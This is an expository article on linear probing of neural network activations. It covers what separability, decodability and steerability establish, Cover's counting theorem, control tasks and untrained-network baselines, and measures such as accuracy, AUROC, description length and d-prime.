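# What linear separability of activations can and cannot establish about model behavior

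## Activations, linear probes and the claims built on them

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information activations hold and what they do. One of the oldest tools for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes little compute. It predicts from the activations alone whether the input has some property, such as being a true sentence or a harmful request. Probes often score well, but researchers have argued for about a decade over whether a good score reveals anything about how the model behaves.

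### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

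h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention's output is added but before the MLP's. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The running vector h is called the residual stream. h_ℓ is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to and including ℓ have added, so whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything downstream uses it.

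### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on hundreds or thousands of labeled inputs, saves the activation at one layer and one token position for each, and fits a classifier to the saved vectors. The model's weights stay fixed. The classifier consists of a vector w, with one entry for each entry of the activation, and a single number b. It gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score above zero counts as a yes. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then the activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, a yes, and (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, a no.

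Each activation h can be drawn as a point in space, black for a true sentence and white for a false one. If the black and white points form two separate clouds, the equation w·h + b = 0 can describe a flat boundary between them, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the black cloud, and changing b shifts the boundary along w. The score w·h + b is positive for points on the black cloud's side of the boundary, and it depends only on a point's position along w.

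Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some w and b define a hyperplane with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. Researchers also use the term loosely when the sets overlap somewhat and a probe classifies, say, 90 percent of the points correctly. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on examples not used to train the probe. Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the mean difference. Logistic regression converts the score w·x + b into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels probable. The mean difference is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other, so it requires no such fitting.

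Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the tool. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it, and tested them on image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error in predicting a picture's class fell almost steadily from layer to layer, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. A later layer computes everything from an earlier one, so it cannot hold more information about the class. The error falls because later layers put that information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A probe score therefore measures how accessible the information is to a linear classifier rather than how much of it there is.

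Alain and Bengio's labels were also the classes that the network was trained to output, and the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier for those classes, so the question of whether the network uses the information hardly arises. It does arise when researchers probe for something the model never had to output, such as parts of speech in a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys this line of work, which goes back to 2015 studies of word vectors, and traces the problem to its design. The model and the probe are trained separately, and nothing in the probe's training refers to the model's own task. Early researchers mostly assumed that the model uses what the probe finds. When researchers began to test this by altering the activations, the results conflicted. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) concluded from a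 study of grammatical agreement that probes can find features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues (2021) concluded that probes do not always do so.

### Two kinds of label

Many probes take their label from the input. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, the probe uses the activation for one option of a multiple-choice question, and the label is 1 if the answer key marks that option as correct, regardless of which option the model chooses. Even so, the paper describes the trained probe as predicting whether an option is correct "according to the language model". If a model nearly always answers correctly, its choices nearly always match the answer key, but they differ on the questions it gets wrong, which are usually the interesting ones.

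Other probes take their label from the model's own success or failure. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, saved the activation at the last token of a question, before the model had produced any of its answer, then let the model answer and graded the result. Their w is the mean difference, average activation on questions answered correctly minus average activation on questions answered wrongly, and their score is

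score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. As few as 160 trivia questions gave a robust direction. It carried over to questions about cities and birth years, and failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

A success label is harder to interpret than a property of the input, because success depends on both the model and the question, and hard questions are hard for most models. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tried to predict one model's successes from a different model's activations. This worked as well as using the model's own activations in mathematics, and for two of the three models tested on factual questions. The models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions, so a probe that detected only difficulty would do well on any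 of them. The paper then scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On those questions, the model's own activations predicted success about 5 percent better than the other model's for facts, and no better for mathematics.

Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and it clearly outperformed them except on trivia and GSM8K. Another model's activations are a stronger baseline than a summary of the text. Even against that baseline, a model's activations on factual questions contain some information specific to that model, but much less than a success probe's headline score would suggest.

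### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

Suppose that a probe on layer 12 tells positive from negative text with 92 percent accuracy on examples it has not seen. The case comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. At least six different claims get built on a score like that:

1. The two classes are separable in this sample.
2. A probe can predict the label on new examples of the same kind.
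3. The probe reads the named property and not something that varies with it.
4. Changing the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behavior as predicted.
5. The model uses the information in its ordinary runs.
6. The information, or the lack of it, explains why the model fails.

The score supports the first two. Joshi and colleagues allow the statement that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, and reject the statements that the model represents sentiment there or that layer 12 computes it. Two small diagrams show what is at stake:

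property → activation → output

property → activation (and no arrow onward)

In both diagrams, the property affects the activation, and a probe can detect that effect. In the second, the output may still depend on the property through another route in the network, in which case the probe's score rises and falls with the model's behavior. Both diagrams predict the same probe scores, so more data or a better classifier won't distinguish them. To do that, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

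**From separating to predicting.** Showing that a probe can predict requires testing it on examples that are neither in its training data nor nearly identical to it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They used w·h + b to directly predict task progress, the fraction of the run still remaining. Because neighboring camera frames from one run look nearly alike, they held out whole runs instead of single frames. A probe with low average error on held-out data of the same kind shows what they call *weak decodability*.

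To show that a probe reads the property it is named for, and doesn't just predict it, the evidence has to separate that property from the features correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports probes that exceeded 50 percent accuracy by using a correlated feature when the concept's own feature was absent from the activations. Their accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that concept probes are often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

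In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, a robot is asked for the red mug in every training scene, so a probe for the height of the requested object might simply track the height of the red mug. They therefore define *strong decodability* to also require that the same probe, without retraining, gives the new correct value when the part of the input that determines the property changes. Their first progress probe had an R² of 0.95 on ordinary data (1 would be perfect prediction), but its output hardly changed when they swapped "pear" for "apple" in the instruction and kept the images the same. Its output probably depended on the images rather than the instruction.

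A second probe, at a deeper layer, responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. It had also been trained on swapped instructions, all labeled as zero progress. This result is weaker than the paper's own definition requires, and a probe could produce it by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's movements.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the information is linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. A researcher who had tried only the first labels might have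 concluded that the board was not linearly decodable.

**From reading to changing.** Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. The definition of *steerability* in Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper makes the prediction exact. Let p be the property's present value and p′ the value it would have in a changed input. The edited activation is

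h̃ = h + ((p′ − p) / ‖w‖²) w

Taking the product with w shows that the probe's reading rises by exactly p′ − p, so the probe now reads the changed value. The property is steerable to the extent that the model then behaves as it would if the input itself had been changed, and a change in behavior alone is not enough.

Progress failed this test in an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They injected a fifth of a task's worth of progress at the first layer, but probes at all later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions stayed far from those of the later stage of the task. They note that they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so the failure does not rule out steering by other means.

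Lee and colleagues credit Park and colleagues (2024) with a proof that reading and steering coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths. The proof covers only the last layer, however, and many probes are applied to middle layers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat steerability as the test of whether a model uses a signal. Joshi and colleagues would not go that far, and their position is stronger because a direction that steers the model may mix several concepts, or may push the model along a route that its normal computation never takes. Evidence that a model ordinarily uses a signal has to involve what the model does with its own activations. Activation patching replaces part of the activation in one run with the same part from another run, so the inserted values are at least ones the model produced itself. Concept erasure projects the activations so that a linear probe can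 no longer predict the label, and the researcher then checks whether the behavior is impaired.

A model can use a piece of information and still fail for an unrelated reason. To attribute failures to that information, a researcher has to show that it is missing or wrong in the failed runs, that correcting it fixes them, and that an equally large change to the activations in a random direction does not. Researchers may be tempted to skip these tests when a probe is trained to separate successes from failures, because it already predicts failure. But the probe's score shows only that activations differ between the two groups, which question difficulty alone could cause.

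Joshi and colleagues use an even stricter standard. A claim about why one particular run failed is a counterfactual, and ordinary patching does not settle it because it leaves open what else should stay the same. This standard seems too strict for most purposes. An intervention that repairs most failures on fresh examples is good evidence about those failures as a group, even if the cause of each one remains uncertain.

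The list is ordered by how strongly the claims are worded, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a direction may steer a model reliably even if it does not cleanly measure any single property.

### The distinction in current practice

Specialists no longer dispute any of this. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say that probes should not be used to claim that a model uses a property or to judge whether a model is safe. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses, which interventions should then test, and for detection tasks where only the presence of the information matters.

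In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the strength of its language. They judged that 53.5 percent of the claims invited a stronger causal reading than the method supports, or 47 percent if certain conventional phrases are not counted as overstatement. Of the 36 claims that rested on purely observational methods, which include probing, 23 used language at the top of the study's strength scale. Language models did the labeling, with only moderate agreement among them, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figures as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

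Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about the word "encodes". The pilot study classifies it with the strongest causal claims, while the survey by Barez and colleagues lists "P is encoded" among the things a probe can properly establish. An author who follows the survey's advice can therefore still make a claim that the pilot study counts as an overstatement.

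## Separation that dimension and input produce on their own

The weakest claim about a probe is that a plane separates the two classes in the researcher's sample. An activation in a mid-sized language model has about 4,000 entries, while researchers often train a probe on a few hundred examples. With so many more dimensions than examples, a separating plane exists even if the labels are random.

### Cover's counting theorem

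The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many points it takes before separation becomes surprising. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered N points in a space of d dimensions. There are 2^N ways to sort them into two classes, and Cover counted those for which some plane through the origin has one class on each side. The theorem is now usually cited from a paper of 1965. The share of labelings that a plane can separate is

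2^(1−N) × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of N−1. The points have to be in general position, which means that in any group of d or fewer, no point is a weighted sum of the others.

The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. Suppose that planes already separate the first N points under some labeling, and a new point arrives. If one of those planes can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labeling gives rise to two separable labelings. If none can, the old labeling fixes the new point's side and gives rise to only one. Write C(N, d) for the number of separable labelings of N points in d dimensions. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the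 old labelings double, and

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Repeating this step gives the formula. In two dimensions, for example, all 4 labelings of two points are separable, as are 6 of the 8 labelings of three points and 8 of the 16 labelings of four.

The formula also gives the probability of fewer than d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is at most d, there are too few tosses to reach d heads, so every labeling is separable. If N = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, and exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. It is heads or tails with equal probability, so half of the labelings are separable.

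Most probes have an offset b, so their planes need not pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every activation makes b one more entry of w, and the theorem then holds with d+1 in place of d. For activations with 4,096 entries, a common size, every labeling of up to 4,097 points is therefore separable, and so are half of all labelings of 8,194 points. The share of separable labelings falls from above 98 percent at 8,000 points to about 1 percent at 8,400.

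However, activations may not be in general position. Random points are, with probability 1, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) treats the condition as weak. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that it usually fails for real data, which tend to concentrate on low-dimensional structures. In their extension of the theorem, capacity depends on the number of dimensions the data span, not the number of entries in each vector. If the activations for a narrow set of prompts all lay in a 300-dimensional subspace, the guarantee would stop at about 300 points instead of 4,097. Many probing studies use datasets small enough that the guarantee would still apply.

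In practice, small training sets are usually perfectly separable. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked small training sets from six datasets at each of 28 layers and found a separating plane in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number may be higher because the search did not always converge.

### Held-out examples and shuffled labels

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a perfect fit is no evidence about the labels; only performance on new examples is. A new point is ambiguous if some of the planes that separate the training set put it in one class and others put it in the other. Cover showed that with random labels, every new point is ambiguous when there are no more training examples than dimensions. When the number of dimensions is large, about half of new points are still ambiguous with three times as many training examples as dimensions, and about a ninth are with ten times as many.

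Probes on real data can do much better than this. Points of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to choose a plane near the middle of the gap between classes. Cover mentioned both effects but left them out of the analysis. A held-out score measures whether the clustering in the training set recurs in examples the probe has not seen.

A probe can fit its training data well and still predict new data very poorly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes, each a small neural network and so more flexible than a linear probe. An answer counted as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses. By this measure, 591 probes fit their training data well, but only 165 of those reached 50 percent on test data. The other 426 scored below 10 percent, so they had memorized their training examples.

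Researchers can check a whole probing procedure by shuffling the labels and training again. If the held-out score stays above chance, information is leaking from the training set into the test set. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this for models that take both pictures and text. The original probes distinguished runs with the picture from "blind" runs with at least 0.99 accuracy at their best layer. With random labels on 1,000 of the same activations, held-out accuracy averaged about 0.48 and did not exceed 0.53 at any layer.

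A probe's failure to separate random halves of one set of runs doesn't quite rule out the possibility that any two sets of inputs would separate, although the paper treats it as doing so. The halves are alike by construction, so the result tells us little about sets that differ in some irrelevant way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) has a more suitable control. Its main probe separates politically sensitive prompts from matched ordinary ones, with only 48 prompts for activations with up to about 4,096 entries. As a control, the study also trains "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If these score as well as the political probe, a high score may show only that the two sets of prompts are about different things.

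Passing a shuffled-label test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the property it was trained to find. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe reached 100 percent accuracy, higher than with any of 5,000 shufflings of its labels, but the format of the tasks explained the whole separation.

### Labels that come in with the words

A network computes its activations from its input, so a label that is readable in the words is often readable in the activations too, whether or not the network uses it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a strong version of this. It assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certainly true. Anyone with the activations could then, in principle, recover the sentence, so the activations contain exactly as much information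 about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does. This means that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network.

Actual probes are limited, so their scores do depend on the network, but a researcher has to measure how much by comparing them with baselines. The simplest baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. A somewhat stronger one uses word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Probing the network's earliest layers shows how much was readable before the later layers processed it, and probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much information about the input the architecture preserves without any learning.

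Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from the language model BERT with fastText word embeddings in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave more information than the embeddings in only five languages, and the gain was always less than 9 percent of the total uncertainty about the label. In the other six, the embeddings did as well or slightly better. In theory the embeddings cannot do better, because the word can also be identified from the activations, so the negative gains must come from imperfectly trained probes. On a second task, naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, the label depends more on the rest of the sentence. BERT did better on this task in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent.

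### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Unlike shuffled labels, these tags can be predicted on new text for any word that occurred in training, but the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag.

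Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a linear probe and with a small neural network that has one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
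| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organized by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence, though that probe still got 71 percent of random tags right.

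Selectivity can also change how layers rank. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe with both the real and the control task. They also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, and how close it came to ELMo depended a great deal on the label being predicted. On the same task, it reached 96.3 percent, almost matching the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it reached 79.9 percent, against 89.7 for the first layer and 84.5 for the second.

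Researchers still use the method and have adapted it to new kinds of label. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

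A control task tests only for the shortcut it was designed to catch. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset were questions and all the harmless ones were statements, a probe that detected only question marks would score perfectly on the real labels and fail on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it didn't detect harmfulness.

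### Presence and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues object to the idea behind selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation contains linguistic structure or only that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues answer that there is no difference in terms of information. To estimate how much information about the label is present, they recommend the most accurate probe, however complex it is. They also point out that maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalize memorizing, since it is part of knowing a language.

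*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested its probe on a control task with random tags. The probe scored 74.48 percent, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags, but a probe can look up a word's tag only if the activations identify the word.

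These objections are correct about whether the information is present, but they make that question uninteresting, because by Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem the information is always present. They concede that simple probes may instead measure how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed one the month before. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, and count the bits this takes, including those needed to send the probe. Labels that follow a simple rule take few bits. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe got 97.5 percent of real tags and 91.9 percent of random ones right, but the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate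 on random tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but the real tags took fewer bits (163 kilobits against 267).

A linear probe's score is better interpreted as a measure of how easily a label can be extracted from the activations, as Alain and Bengio's results on image networks suggested. The network can still affect that score, since training can make a label much easier to extract without adding any information about it.

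### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Some regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

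*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Many components of the activations correlated with the label at the usual 5 percent significance level, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance on held-out sentences. The correlations are easier to deal with than the probe result, because a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The same correction is needed whenever a researcher tries every layer and reports the best one, since about two of 40 layers will pass a 5 percent threshold by chance.

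The harder cases are probes that beat chance by a wide margin on an untrained network. Such a network still gives each word its own random vector, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, as Lee and colleagues note in another context. A linear probe can therefore detect the vector for "terrible" in a sentence's average activation with little interference from the other words. This helps it predict sentiment because reviews that contain "terrible" are mostly negative.

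The paper's remedy is to compare a trained network with untrained copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researcher gives the network fresh random weights B times, trains a probe on each copy, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means untrained networks rarely do as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three probing tasks with B = 100.

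For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies. At a 5 percent threshold, this means at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the trained network at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have detected it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies. According to the paper, this result should not be taken to mean that the other layers lack the information. Much of that information is available in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers, so the comparison measures only what training adds.

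The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Earlier researchers had taken success at this as a sign that language models contain a model of the world. For this task, the untrained copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. The trained layers therefore add some information about location, but much of it is already in the word vectors. Those vectors also come from training, so the result doesn't rule out that the model learned geography.

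The paper recommends that researchers report which baseline they used, because different baselines test different things. A model with random weights throughout tests whether training matters at all, while a model with random layers on top of trained word vectors tests what the layers contribute. The paper also lists a random rotation of the activations, but this baseline is useless for an ordinary linear probe because rotating the probe's weight vector w in the same way gives exactly the same scores.

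The paper also recommends that researchers report the uncertainty of their results and state whether a claim is descriptive or causal. It classifies the inference from "linearly decodable" to "the network computes it" as a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The test against untrained copies takes little compute, because the trained model needs no retraining and twenty copies are enough for a p-value just under 0.05.

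## Accuracy, AUROC and cluster distance as measures of separation

When a probe beats its baselines on held-out examples, researchers still have to choose a measure of how well it separates the classes. The same probe can look nearly perfect by one measure and almost useless by another.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on how common each class is. If a test set has two negatives for each positive, always answering "no" scores 66.7 percent without using the activations. A probe therefore has to beat this majority-class rate rather than 50 percent.

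Very different probes can also have the same accuracy. On that test set, a probe that flags 90 percent of the positives and 40 percent of the negatives has an accuracy of 70 percent, and so does a probe that flags 10 percent of the positives and none of the negatives. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives, is 75 percent for the first probe and 55 percent for the second. It is 50 percent for a probe that always answers "no", whatever the class sizes.

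Both kinds of accuracy depend on the offset b, which sets the threshold for a yes. If new activations all shift along w, a probe can score every positive above every negative and still put them all on the same side of its boundary. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers all thresholds. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate (the share of positives that the probe flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that it flags). The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second, and AUROC is the area under the curve.

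A high AUROC on held-out examples is evidence that w ranks new examples roughly correctly, but it does not establish that any particular threshold gives acceptable decisions. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, so subtracting it from an AUROC is not very meaningful. This matters for a clinical triage study discussed later.

Two probes with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at the thresholds that matter. Suppose probe A scores half of the positives above every negative, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for the negatives. Probe B scores half of the negatives below every positive, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for the positives. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, probe A catches 50.5 percent of the positives and probe B catches 2 percent.

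### Rare positives

Low false-positive rates matter most when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are positive, and a detector has 95 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the positives and 4,995 of the 99,900 negatives, so only about 1.9 percent of its alarms are right. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Its accuracy is 95 percent, while always answering "no" would score 99.9 percent.

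The true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate is more informative for such uses. With the same bell curves, raising the threshold until only 0.1 percent of negatives trigger an alarm lowers the true-positive rate to about 58 percent. The detector then raises about 58 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 37 percent of its alarms are correct.

Measuring performance at such a threshold takes many negatives. In a test set with 200 negatives, one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, so the set is too small to estimate a rate of 0.1 percent. The result also applies only to negatives like those in the test set. If the test negatives are all recipes and the deployed detector is run on medical questions, the false-positive rate may be much higher.

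### Description length

Accuracy and AUROC are computed after training, so they do not reflect how much data the probe needed. Minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits that Voita and Titov count for sending the labels to someone who has the activations, does reflect this. In the simpler of their two versions, the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels with a fixed-length code, which takes log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has all the labels. The total length in bits is

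L = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ p(y)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and the sum runs over all later labels. p(y) is the probability that the most recent probe gives to the correct label. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs many bits. If a probe learns the rule from a few examples, most of the labels are cheap to send.

Description length varied less than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size and depth of the probe. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

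Class imbalance can make description length misleading too. If 1 label in 1,000 is positive, a probe that has learned only this rate needs about 0.011 bits per label, which is 88 times shorter than the fixed-length code. It is fairer to compare the probe with a code that already uses the class frequencies. A short description length then supports the claim that the label is easy to extract from the activations, but a confound that is easy to extract would shorten it just as much.

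### Distances between clusters

Other measures describe how far apart the two clouds of activations are. The discriminability index d′ compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class, along one chosen direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines it as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the two classes along the direction, and v₊ and v₋ are the variances of those scores. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for d′ then correspond to AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. AUROC hardly changes once the classes are well separated, while d′ keeps growing, and Braun prefers d′ for this reason.

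The choice of scale can change how strong a result looks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a linear map to transfer probes from one language model to another. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probes. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the same AUROCs to d′, the transferred probes kept only 65 to 79 percent.

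d′ is inflated when it is measured on the same activations used to find the direction. Random error pushes the two class averages apart along the line that joins them, even if the classes do not differ. In that case, with n examples per class and activations that vary equally in all D dimensions, d′ is about √(2D/n), or about 4 for 500 examples per class and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually less severe, but only measuring d′ on held-out activations removes it.

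Some cluster measures use all dimensions at once. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance a to the other members of its own class with its average distance b to the members of the other class. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A related measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*:

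SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean difference, and Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the variances of the positive and negative classes, each summed over all dimensions.

These measures can be close to zero even when a plane separates the classes almost perfectly. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class averages are 6 apart. Along the line between the averages, d′ is 6 and the AUROC is above 0.9999. But two points of the same class are typically 90.5 apart and two of different classes 90.7 apart, because most of the distance comes from the other 4,095 dimensions. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.002, and the SNR is about 0.004. So a low score on either measure is not evidence against linear separability. The label accounts for much of the overall variation in the activations when the score is high,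 which can happen because the classes differ in something as broad as topic or length.

Papers often also include t-SNE or UMAP plots, which arrange high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Both methods are designed to keep each point near its closest neighbors, but neither reliably preserves larger distances. The sizes of the clusters and the gap between them can change with the settings while the activations stay the same, and t-SNE can produce apparent clusters from random noise. If the two classes form separate clusters in a plot, that suggests most points have neighbors of the same class. A plot that mixes the classes is little evidence against linear separability, because in the example above a point's nearest neighbors would often belong to the other class even though a plane separates the classes.

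### Choosing a layer and splitting the data

All these scores are too high if the researcher uses the test data to make choices, most commonly by probing every layer and reporting the best one. With 100 balanced test examples, the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 32 independent such probes would score about 60 percent on average. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the inflation is smaller, though not zero.

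The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of held-out examples and measure the score on another, or to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs at about 44 percent of each model's depth. They selected the best steering direction on one held-out set and measured its advantage on a second.

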